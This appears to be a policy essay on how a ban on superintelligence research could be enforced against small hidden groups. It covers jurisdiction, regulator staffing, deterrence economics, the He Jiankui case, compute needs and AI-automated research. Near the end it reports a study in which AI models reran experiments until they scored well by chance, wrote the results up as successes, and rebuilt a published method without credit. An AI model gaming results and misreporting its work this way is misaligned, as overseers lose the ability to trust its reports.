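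Congress could instead regulate the people doing the research, since American citizens remain subject to American law abroad if a statute clearly says so. Since October 2022, export rules have required them to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. A research ban could follow that model, though it would not bind a foreign co-founder who had gone home.

An American court needs jurisdiction over a foreign company before it can order the company to do anything. A state court generally has jurisdiction only if the company is based in the state or the dispute arises from the company's dealings there. Federal courts may have wider jurisdiction, since the Supreme Court held in 2025 that the constitutional limits on them are looser when Congress has authorised the case. An American court could fairly easily establish jurisdiction over a startup that moved to Singapore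 but kept its Californian investors, customers and cloud account. An American cloud company must hand over data it controls in response to a valid warrant, even if it stores the data abroad.

Extradition is slower and depends on the other country. Most treaties require that the conduct be a serious crime in both places, so a country that permits AGI research would normally refuse to extradite anyone to the United States for it. Even where a treaty applies, extradition can take years. New Zealand police arrested Kim Dotcom, the founder of the file-sharing site Megaupload, at America's request in January 2012, but New Zealand's justice minister did not sign the extradition order until August 2024. American authorities took the site itself offline almost at once by seizing its web addresses. An AI project could be harder to shut down, because it doesn't need a public website.

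A state can occasionally bargain for a company to stay. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, California Attorney General Bonta secured a promise that it would remain in the state, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI began as a charity and Bonta supervises charitable assets, which gave him leverage he would not have over an ordinary startup.

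If one country declines to enforce a ban, the others have to pressure its government. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before a developer elsewhere did. Their draft treaty is therefore meant to include every country. It would offer members access to AI infrastructure and use sanctions, visa bans and chip export controls against holdouts, with more forceful disruption as a last resort.

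Those estimates concern national industries. A startup that fled to a holdout country would have only the chips and electricity available there, and export controls could keep that supply small. It could still do research that needed few chips and publish the results for use elsewhere. The United States and China would probably put a lot of pressure on a government that sheltered a large laboratory. It is less clear that they would do so over twenty people in a rented office, and the host government might not know the group was there.

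### Staff and budgets

Legal powers are of little use without people to exercise them. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight state lawyers alongside Bonta. California wouldn't sue all 119 "neolabs" that Leonis Capital counted, and lawyers handle more than one case, but even ten such suits at once would be a heavy load for one office.

The AI Office had just over 125 staff in 2025, and only some of them work on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. The US Federal Trade Commission had around 1,200 staff to cover most of the American economy. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) says reports emerged at the end of September 2026 that the commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other AI developers. Government pay also makes hiring difficult, because most federal civil servants can't earn much more than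 $200,000 a year, far below what leading laboratories offer experienced researchers.

Nuclear power has much closer supervision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs about 2,800 people and oversees 94 commercial reactors, or roughly 30 staff per reactor, though many of them work on other uses of nuclear material. Gun dealers get far less supervision. Federal inspectors may visit each dealer once a year without a warrant, but in 2023 they carried out only about 8,700 inspections among some 130,000 licence holders, a rate of about one visit per dealer every fifteen years.

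Regular inspection of startups that operate openly would be affordable. If a team of five auditors spends two weeks at each firm and works 46 weeks a year, it can visit 23 firms, so 26 auditors could inspect all 119 neolabs each year. If the law covered everyone with more than a handful of chips, and there were 5,000 such owners, the same schedule would take almost 1,100 auditors, about as many people as work at the Federal Trade Commission. A regulator could reduce that number by visiting most small owners at random every few years and assigning its best investigators to follow up tips.

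## Penalties and whether they deter a small firm

Inspectors can visit only the firms they know about, so a ban relies on fear of punishment to restrain everyone else. In the usual economic model, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, people weigh what they might gain from a crime against what they might lose. A penalty deters a breach if:

chance of punishment × loss from punishment > expected gain

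Suppose a forbidden project would earn $50 million, the fine is $100 million and the chance of punishment is 60%. A rich firm expects to lose $60 million, so it obeys the law. A firm that owns only $5 million can't pay more than that, so it expects to lose $3 million and goes ahead. Doubling the fine would double the rich firm's expected loss but leave the small firm's at $3 million.

Confiscating the profits helps, but not enough to deter a small firm. The firm would then keep its $50 million only if it escaped punishment. That 40% chance is worth $20 million, which is still far more than $3 million. The chance of punishment would have to exceed 91% to deter the firm.

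### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people "judgment-proof" if they can't pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects people who might cause accidents. In his model, they choose the level of care that minimises:

cost of care + chance of an accident × (the harm or their assets, whichever is smaller)

Someone with $30,000 can't pay more than that, so they treat a possible $100,000 judgment like a possible $30,000 one. As a result, they take too little care and take up dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. If an AI system could cause a catastrophe, even the largest AI companies would be unable to pay for all the harm. With fines, the problem mainly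 affects small firms.

In the example, the possible loss has to exceed $83 million to outweigh the gain. The San Francisco laboratory that raised $1 billion could have paid that when the money arrived. But the money was meant for chips and salaries, and much of it might be gone by the time a court ruled. The laboratory's $6 billion valuation wouldn't help, because investors would be very unlikely to pay that much for a company convicted of illegal research.

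More encouragingly, Shavell found that a negligence rule can induce proper care in some people who are too poor for strict liability to make them careful enough. Under strict liability, people pay for any harm they cause, so care only makes a payment less likely. Under a negligence rule, people who take proper care owe nothing, which gives them a stronger reason to take it. Similarly, a small AI firm that expected to lose $3 million for failing to register and keep logs would spend $200,000 to do both, but it wouldn't give up a $50 million project to avoid the same loss. Fines may therefore be enough to make a small firm register and keep logs, but not to make it obey the ban itself.

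### Punishing founders, staff, investors and suppliers

A fine can't take more than a firm's assets, but a legislature can also punish people connected with the firm. The table shows the lowest chance of punishment that would deter each party, calculated by dividing the party's gain by its possible loss. The shares and profits are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody would accept a prison term for less than $50 million.

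| Who | Gain from the project | Loss from punishment | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with $5 million | $50 million | $5 million | No chance is high enough |
| Founder with a 30% share | $15 million | Prison, equal to $50 million | 30% |
| Investor with a 20% share | $10 million | $100 million fine | 10% |
| Engineer with a 1% share | $500,000 | Prison, equal to $50 million | 1% |
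| Cloud company | $30,000 profit | $100 million fine | 0.03% |

Prison deters even people who have no money, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets a maximum sentence of 20 years. In their summary, Sanders and Casar also propose punishing attempts to break or evade the ban, so prosecutors wouldn't have to wait until a group succeeded. They compare the 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Some of those penalties are harsher, as American law sets a minimum of 25 years for privately making an atomic weapon.

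Staff should be easier to deter than founders because they risk the same prison sentence for a much smaller reward. A ban might therefore stop a project by making it hard to hire staff, even if the founders accepted the risk. But if long prison sentences are combined with vague definitions, an engineer who can't tell whether a tool "greatly" accelerates AI research may refuse lawful work as well. A wrongful conviction would harm that engineer far more than a fine would harm a company. Shavell also points out that criminal penalties are expensive for society to impose.

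Investors and suppliers have the money to pay fines that the firm can't. Shavell thinks making related parties liable reduces risk to the extent that they have assets at stake and can control what the offender does. A lead investor with a board seat meets both conditions. A cloud company has even less reason to take the risk, since its profit from one small customer is tiny compared with the fine.

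If suppliers were punished for any customer's breach, a cloud company could protect itself by turning away every small AI customer, including the innocent ones. A fairer rule would punish only suppliers who knew about the breach or skipped required checks. Neither rule would affect a group that funds itself and already owns its chips.

### Dissolution and licences

According to the sponsors' summary, companies that break the ban would also face the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, a government technology publication, describes this as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business.

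Dissolution is a severe threat to a company whose lawful business is very valuable. At a 60% chance of punishment, the owners of a company worth $6 billion would expect to lose $3.6 billion. If the lawful business of the firm with $5 million were worth $20 million, its owners would expect to lose $12 million, less than the project's $50 million gain. They could also start another company the following week, using any weights they had kept. The court would also need to order the destruction of the weights and bar the founders from running another AI company. Dissolution couldn't be used against the twenty friends in a hidden group if they never formed a company.

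A licence gives a firm something to lose besides its assets. If the firm with $5 million also had a licence it expected to earn $90 million from, a 60% chance of losing both would cost it $57 million on average, enough to deter it. The Act's federal charters would work the same way for large developers, but most small ones fall below the Act's 10^25 threshold, so they would have no charter to lose.

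Licensing smaller firms would extend this threat to them, though it would also mean more paperwork. Cases would be easier to prove, because a prosecutor would only have to show that a group had trained a model of a certain size without a licence, not that it was trying to build superintelligence. Cloud companies could check a customer's licence before renting out chips.

### Insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance makes a firm pay for risks in advance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The harm averages $10,000, but without insurance this person expects to pay only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, so the person must consider half of the average harm before starting.

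Whether insurance also leads to more care depends on whether the insurer can observe the owner's precautions. If the insurer can see a precaution that cuts the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point, it can lower the premium on $500,000 of cover by $500. Without insurance, the same precaution would save the owner only $100. If the insurer can't see the precaution, the owner may get no discount and have less reason to take care, because the insurer would pay for the damage.

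An insurer could inspect an AI firm's security and how it tests dangerous models, but would find it much harder to judge whether a new line of research was likely to produce a dangerous system. Insurers also have no long record of AI accidents to base prices on. Nuclear operators in the United States must carry about $500 million of private cover for each site, and few startups could afford that much, even if an insurer offered it. Insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate crimes, so insurance suits accidents at lawful firms better than breaches of a ban.

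A bond is money that a firm deposits beforehand and forfeits if it breaks the rules. Coal companies in the United States have to post bonds before they mine, so that the state can restore the land if they go bankrupt. To deter the firm in the example, a regulator would have to require a deposit of more than $78 million on top of the $5 million the firm owns, and the firm doesn't have that money.

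Shavell objects that minimum asset requirements exclude firms that could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst case, such as a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000 that might cause several million dollars of damage. Requiring AGI developers to post a deposit raises the same problem. A bonding company could guarantee the deposit for a fee and would have good reason to investigate the firm first. It might well refuse a startup with no revenue, and the requirement would then effectively ban poor developers. That may be acceptable for large training runs, but it would be hard to justify for a student's experiment.

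### Why certainty matters more than severity

In Becker's model, a legislature can make up for weak detection with harsher punishment. A 1% chance of a $10 billion fine has the same expected cost as a certain fine of $100 million. This would make an AI ban cheaper to enforce, since raising a maximum sentence costs far less than hiring inspectors. However, evidence from criminology suggests that harsher punishment is a poor substitute for detection.

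The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, describes even "draconian punishment" as an ineffective deterrent if criminals think they have only a slim chance of getting caught. Nagin's later review in *Deterrence* refines this claim, concluding that the likelihood of being caught by the authorities deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In their 2017 review of the research, the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary also found stronger evidence that police numbers deter crime than that longer sentences do.

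Nagin relies particularly on five studies, including one of California's "three strikes" law, which threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years to life for a third. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among people with two strikes than among similar people with one, but the cost of such long imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. In Richmond, Virginia, a programme that sent gun offenders to federal court for much longer sentences had no apparent effect on gun homicides. Two other studies looked at young people who had just become old enough for adult courts, where penalties are much harsher, and found no convincing fall in offending.

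The fifth was a randomised trial of ways to make people pay overdue court fines. The imminent threat of even a short jail term was very effective. Nagin concludes that punishment has to be unpleasant but needn't be extreme, and that adding years to an already long sentence has little effect, perhaps none.

At the highest leak rate in Grimes's model, a group of twenty had a 2.4% chance of exposure over five years. If every exposure led to the full 20 years in prison, each member's expected sentence would be less than six months. The real figure would be lower, because the authorities also have to identify the members, prove the case and persuade a judge to impose the maximum. Raising the maximum to 40 years would double the expected sentence, as would doubling the chance of exposure, but Nagin's evidence suggests that the higher chance of exposure would deter far more people.

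These studies mostly concern street crime. AI researchers differ from the people studied because they have careers, work visas and professional reputations that they could lose as soon as they are arrested. Nagin argues that such informal consequences, including the disapproval of family and friends, can outweigh the official penalty and may depend more on getting caught than on the sentence. Researchers may therefore be easier to deter than most offenders. But they are also better at estimating risks, and might break the law if they learned that the state could rarely find a small cluster.

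A small firm's perceived risk of getting caught matters as well as the actual risk. The National Institute of Justice notes that police deter crime by strengthening criminals' perception that they will get caught. An authority could publicise inspections and promptly bring a few cases for modest penalties, which might deter firms more than waiting years to make an example of one.

### Scher's estimate of the remaining research

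Scher expects a ban to cut total effort on frontier AI research to about 1–10% of its former level, but calls this an informal and speculative estimate that depends on how credible enforcement is. The estimate rests on three general points: people and companies usually obey the law, partly from fear of punishment; illegal research would become shameful; and investors would withdraw. The only evidence Scher cites for these points is a 2013 essay by Nagin, who gives no figure for researchers and says that deterrence depends on detection.

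The estimate is plausible for the whole industry because a few companies do most of the research. If the large companies did 95% of it and all of them stopped, the total would fall by 95% even if every small group carried on as before. Scher could therefore be right about the total even if the ban deterred no small developers.

Some researchers would stop willingly. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Because they volunteered their support, it is weak evidence of how their colleagues would behave. If 30,000 people now do relevant research and their number fell by the same proportion as research effort, between 300 and 3,000 would continue,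 enough for 15 to 150 groups of twenty. Many of them, though, would probably work alone or for foreign governments.

Alcohol prohibition in the United States is a rough comparison. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60–70% within several years. A ban on frontier research should do better, because fewer people want to do that research and it is harder than making alcohol. But the later rise in drinking shows that early results can overstate how well a ban works.

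A country that passed a ban could test Scher's figure by measuring the computing power that went into frontier research beforehand, then using chip inspections, cloud records and anonymous surveys of researchers to estimate how much continued afterward. Publications would be a poor measure because researchers who stopped publishing might still be working in secret. Officials would also need to count small groups separately, since the departure of one large company could hide any change among them. A narrower law, such as a cap on the share of computing that goes into research, could provide some of this evidence sooner.

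### Profit and conviction

A ban affects profit-seeking developers partly by reducing what they can earn. A firm can't openly advertise an illegal model, sign contracts for it or sell shares in the company that owns it. If these obstacles cut the expected gain in the first example from $50 million to $2 million, the expected loss of $3 million would deter even the small firm. Most startups exist to make money, so many would probably move to lawful AI products without being prosecuted. The exceptions would be firms that could sell the results abroad or use them privately, for example to trade shares.

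People who act from conviction may not care about the market. Someone who believes that AGI will cure most diseases, or that a hostile government will build it unless they do so first, might value success more than any fortune. They may also accept prison for doing what they think is right. The model still applies, but the gain may be too large for any realistic penalty to outweigh. The authorities would have to find such people and cut off their supply of chips, or persuade them that they were wrong.

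People who believe strongly in their work can also be easier to find, because they are likely to want to convince others. The most worrying group would be one that was certain it was right and felt no need for recognition. In practice, motives are often mixed. Researchers may want to help humanity and also to become rich and famous, and a penalty that removed the prospect of wealth and fame might change some of their minds.

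### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, produced the first known babies with edited genes. His team used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, on embryos from couples in which the man had HIV. They aimed to disable the gene CCR5, which most strains of the virus rely on to enter cells. One woman gave birth to twin girls that year, and another had a baby in 2019.

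Chinese rules already prohibited this. Health ministry standards from 2003 barred fertility clinics from altering the genes of human embryos for reproduction, and research guidelines from the same year banned implanting embryos that had been used for research. But these were administrative rules, and no criminal statute specifically mentioned gene-edited embryos.

Investigators from Guangdong province reported in January 2019 that He Jiankui had secretly assembled a team starting in June 2016, raised the money himself and used a forged ethics certificate. The team recruited eight couples, one of which dropped out. It had other people take blood tests in place of the HIV-positive men, whom the rules barred from fertility treatment.

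Several scientists abroad knew at least part of the plan, but none of them raised the alarm publicly. He Jiankui had discussed it with three Stanford faculty members, Stephen Quake, William Hurlbut and Matthew Porteus. Stanford later found that they had not taken part in the research and had raised serious concerns with him. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello disapproved and asked not to be told more, but he stayed on as an adviser for months. Michael Deem, He's former supervisor at Rice University in Texas, was more closely involved and reportedly attended meetings at which couples gave their consent.

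He Jiankui's project became public largely because he was preparing to announce it. He hired an American publicist, gave the Associated Press interviews in advance, recorded videos and sent a paper to a journal. In November 2018 he entered the trial in a public Chinese registry. The journalist Antonio Regalado found the entry and published the story in MIT Technology Review on November 25, three days before He Jiankui was due to speak at a conference in Hong Kong. Within hours, the Associated Press published its story and He Jiankui released his videos.

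In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, because the law had no closer offence. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The court found that all three had acted for fame and profit.

China then changed its criminal law, and since March 2021 implanting a gene-edited human embryo has been a separate crime, punishable by up to three years in prison in serious cases and seven in especially serious ones. The new maximum is higher than the sentence He Jiankui received, though not enormously. The larger change is that scientists can now read exactly what is illegal, and prosecutors no longer have to treat a research project as unlicensed medicine.

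The case suggests that a small team can break a research ban for two years while working with hospitals, patients and foreign experts. Several outsiders who knew about the work were uneasy, but they had no duty to report it and no obvious office to tell. An AI project would need fewer outsiders, so a well-known place to report it would matter even more. The discovery also came too late to prevent the births, and an authority might likewise learn of an AI model only after its developer had copied the weights.

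He Jiankui's desire for recognition both drove the project and exposed it. An AI group that wanted scientific credit would also risk exposure, because it would have to describe its work to somebody, but a group that only wanted to use its model wouldn't have to. The case is weaker evidence about whether the threat of prison would have deterred him, because the rules he broke set no specific prison sentence. In one of his videos he compared the likely criticism with the panic over the first IVF baby in 1978, so he may have expected people to thank him eventually.

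Another scientist did hold back after the scandal. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to implant edited embryos too. After other scientists criticised the plan and Russia's health ministry called it premature, he said he wouldn't proceed without official permission. The critics and the ministry could object in time because he had announced his plan in advance.

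## How far a small hidden project could get

Some people would ignore a ban whatever the penalty, and the authorities would not find all of them. How much that matters depends on what a small group could do before anyone noticed. It might look for better training methods, train a strong model from scratch, or improve or use an existing model. Training from scratch needs far more computing power than the other two.

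### Finding better methods

Scher's figure that about half the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 needed less than eight H100s to develop comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 techniques that the developers had used in pretraining, including those carried over from earlier versions of the two models. For each technique, Barnett added up the computation used for every model in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the chips.

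Some of the techniques took very little computation to develop. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored could repeat all those experiments in under two hours. Nine of the 36 techniques used almost no computation, since many were just faster ways of doing the same calculations. Some of these still needed a lot of chips for a short test. ZeRO, a method of splitting a model across chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

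Barnett then worked out how many of the techniques researchers could have developed under various computing caps. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap on total operations at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that computing caps alone are unlikely to slow the search for better methods dramatically.

Developing these ideas may well have taken more computing power than Barnett estimated. Papers mostly leave out failed experiments, and Barnett counted only the first demonstration of each idea, not the later work of showing that it held up in larger models. The estimate also excludes methods that companies keep secret. However, researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to economise, and a group with only a few might have managed with less.

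For a group of twenty, I think the more serious problem is selection.

Meta and DeepSeek picked these techniques out of a huge published literature after other people had found out which ones worked. Each successful experiment may have been cheap, but nobody knew beforehand which ones would succeed. A small group could afford any single experiment and still spend years on ones that fail.

The computation used to develop new techniques has also grown, by a factor of about 2.5 a year among techniques that used a significant amount. If that continues, the typical new technique in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s to develop.

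A small group might not benefit much from a discovery either, because some advances save less computation at small scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the older network design they replaced. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 350. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data reduced it by another factor of 3.7. Together, the two advances account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

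Advances like these are hard to recognise on a few chips because they look modest at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues even raise the possibility of methods that make small models worse and large ones better. A group working in secret would discard such a method after testing it on small models.

But the experiments used very small models, the largest with 29 million parameters, and "2023 compute levels" refers to runs of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could finish such a run in 24 days at 40% of peak speed. A hidden group could therefore get nearly all the benefit of the transformer, which is public anyway, but it would miss out on any future method that helps only in runs thousands of times larger. The experiments also cover nothing after 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning, where small teams have fared better.

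### Training a strong model from nothing

Almost anyone can now afford to train a model as good as GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a page. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, reported in early 2026 that his free software could do this in about three hours on eight H100s, for $73. He estimated that the original training cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. That rate includes the effect of cheaper hardware, so it is near the slow end of the estimates of algorithmic progress.

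A respectable modern model costs a lot more. Arcee AI, an American company with about 30 staff, released Trinity Large in January 2026. It trained the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips for 33 days, and said the whole project cost about $20 million, including salaries and data. The model uses 13 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula its training took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft treaty would narrowly forbid a training run of that size, while Californian and European law would not treat the model as a frontier one. In Arcee's own tests, it did about as well as Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that was then nine months old and well behind the leading models.

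Arcee did all this openly, raising money from investors, naming its computing and data partners, and publishing the results. A hidden group with the same $20 million would struggle to spend it, because it would have to rent a cluster of that size from an owner who could ask what it was for. On 16 H100s of its own, training would take the group nearly seven years.

Better methods can replace a good deal of computing. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 with 30.8 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed no better. But V3 still took about 2,000 chips, and DeepSeek's chief executive complained that his problem was getting advanced chips, never money.

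Sixteen chips can do 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so for them to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the necessary computation would have to fall 10,000-fold. As a rough estimate, that would take more than eight years at 3-fold a year, the slow end of Barnett's range, and a little over two years at 60-fold. The slow rate seems the better guide for people who can't test their ideas at scale, and a ban that discouraged research elsewhere would lengthen both estimates. The trend also might not continue that far.

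### Improving or running a model that already exists

A group that starts from someone else's model benefits from a training run it could not have afforded. The cheapest way to do this is to download an open model.

*s1*, a January 2025 paper by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, describes one of the cheapest examples. They took an open model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it further on 1,000 carefully chosen problems with worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs. The new model beat o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, by up to 27% on competition mathematics.

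Other projects have gone further with more chips. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, its reasoning model, mainly by rewarding it for correct answers. It later put the cost of this step at $294,000. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, built INTELLECT-3 in 2025 by training an open Chinese model for two months on 512 Nvidia H200 chips.

| Project | Starting point | Computing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
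| Karpathy's GPT-2 equivalent | Nothing | 8 H100s for 3 hours | $73 |
| Trinity Large | Nothing | 2,048 B300s for 33 days | About $20 million for the whole effort |
| s1 | Alibaba's open model | 16 H100s for 26 minutes | $14–21 at $2–3 per chip-hour |
| DeepSeek's R1 | DeepSeek's V3 | 512 H800s for about 12 days | $294,000 |
| INTELLECT-3 | An open Chinese model | 512 H200s for two months | About $1.5–2.2 million at the same rents |

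The s1 result is less alarming than it sounds, and the 32-billion-parameter model it produced is not a general intelligence. The worked solutions came from Google's Gemini, a much stronger model, and Alibaba's model had already learned most of its mathematics. The gains were in a subject where answers are easy to check. Other researchers later found signs that the training data for Alibaba's models included some popular mathematics tests, which would inflate their scores.

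Still, s1 is the only project in the table that improved a strong model and that a hidden group could easily reproduce on its own hardware. It used about 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the draft treaty's threshold for requiring permission. Repeating R1's training on 16 H100s would take more than a year, and the model is too big to train on them by ordinary methods. Repeating INTELLECT-3's training on them would take more than five years. To do either in a reasonable time, a group would have to rent a cluster, and the cloud company would then know something about the project.

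Running a model is easier still, because 16 H100s have just enough memory for one copy of a leading open model.

The quality of the group's model would depend on how far open models trail the best ones. Epoch AI estimated the gap at about a year in 2024 and at an average of three months in October 2025. The best open models are now mostly Chinese and are still some months behind. These comparisons use released models, and the leading companies have better ones in-house, so the true gap is wider. If a ban stopped new releases, a hidden group would have only the models that were already public.

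The cost of using a model is falling fast too. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been dropping about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents, which is far faster than the average.

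This fall is in the cost of running models, not training them. Part of it reflects competition and the efficiency of serving millions of customers at once, which a group with two servers doesn't have. But part of it comes from improvements in smaller models, and anyone who downloads a better small model gets that part of the saving for free.

### Using AI in place of staff

Scher argues that automated research would let a secret project avoid recruiting experts. The argument depends on whether AI can do the whole job of reading papers, proposing an experiment, writing the code, running it and deciding what to try next.

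The fullest evidence on whether AI can do this work comes from a large company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the source of the doubling that Schlangen cited against the Sanders bill. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR* (2026), scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

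METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

The headline figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement partly on trust.

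By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The company's own capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. When one of its models scored above the trend, the company credited extra computing and organisational investment.

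Both reports can be right, because they measure different companies with different indexes. METR, an outside evaluator, looked at growth in test scores, including those of unreleased models, while DeepMind was describing itself. DeepMind's position also seems to have shifted. According to *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体, DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that progress in recursive self-improvement had contributed to the company's recent gains and quicker releases. He added that Google would not give up human supervision entirely.

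### Why the same tools would do less for a hidden group

A laboratory with a huge supply of chips can make good use of automated researchers. It doesn't follow that twenty people with two servers can. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out a simple model that helps to separate the two cases. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment. In the model, research labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

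rate of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If better methods have to arrive two to three times as fast and the company has no extra computing power for experiments, research labour must increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that AI may now be multiplying the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten. Anthropic staff informally reported a multiplier of about twelve.

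Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s for experiments, 6,250 times as many as a small group with 16. By the same formula, even with as much labour as the company, the group would take about 79 times as long to find the same improvements, so it would need more than six years to match a month of the company's progress. It would also have less labour, because automated researchers run on chips too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than outsiders do.

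I wouldn't rely heavily on the figure of 79. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, and Scher points out that researchers have not publicly established how much a shortage of computing limits frontier research. The group would do better than this figure if many good ideas need only a few chips, as Barnett's list suggests, and worse if the best ideas show their value only at scale.

Owen and Bye (2026) provide some direct evidence on what automated researchers achieve with modest computing. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, they gave two leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 chip-hours each to invent a technique for the later stages of training. The technique had to do as well as one that human researchers had described in a recent paper, which neither model had seen. If the chips were H100s, a cluster of 16 could supply 3,000 chip-hours in about eight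 days.

Neither model came close to matching the human technique. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of its improvement, but the model's method slowed training down, and the figure fell to 15% after adjusting for time. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, then wrote up the results as if they had succeeded.

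The misleading reports may be worse for a hidden group than the low scores. A company has plenty of specialists to check an AI system's claims, but a group that turned to AI because it lacked specialists could waste months of scarce computing on a reported discovery that was only noise.

Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published technique without acknowledging it. This suggests that AI still has difficulty carrying out ideas, in addition to coming up with them. This was only one task, though, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than those of a year ago would have.

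AI agents can already do easier kinds of research. In March 2026 Karpathy let an agent run experiments on his software for training small models for about two days. It found around 20 changes that together cut the training time by 11%. These were adjustments to an existing design, the kind a patient engineer would eventually find, but one person got them with very little hardware.

AI models have improved even faster at reproducing other people's work, which is mostly what a hidden group would be doing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the test had become too easy to be useful. A group with the published code for a good method could probably get it running with fewer skilled engineers than it would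 have needed two years ago.

The trend matters more than any single result. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models, which are closer to what an outsider could use, and found that they too were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The models that failed Owen and Bye's test were closed, but if open models keep trailing closed ones by some months, a group will soon be able to download one as capable and use it without any company screening its requests.

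### What governments could not reverse

Barnett's *The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. It considers four reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and other countries' refusal to accept inspections. It considers six difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and methods for training one model across many sites.

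The other five are almost impossible to reverse:

- continued progress in training methods
- new approaches to AI that need much less computing, or that get dangerous results by running a model for longer
- the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
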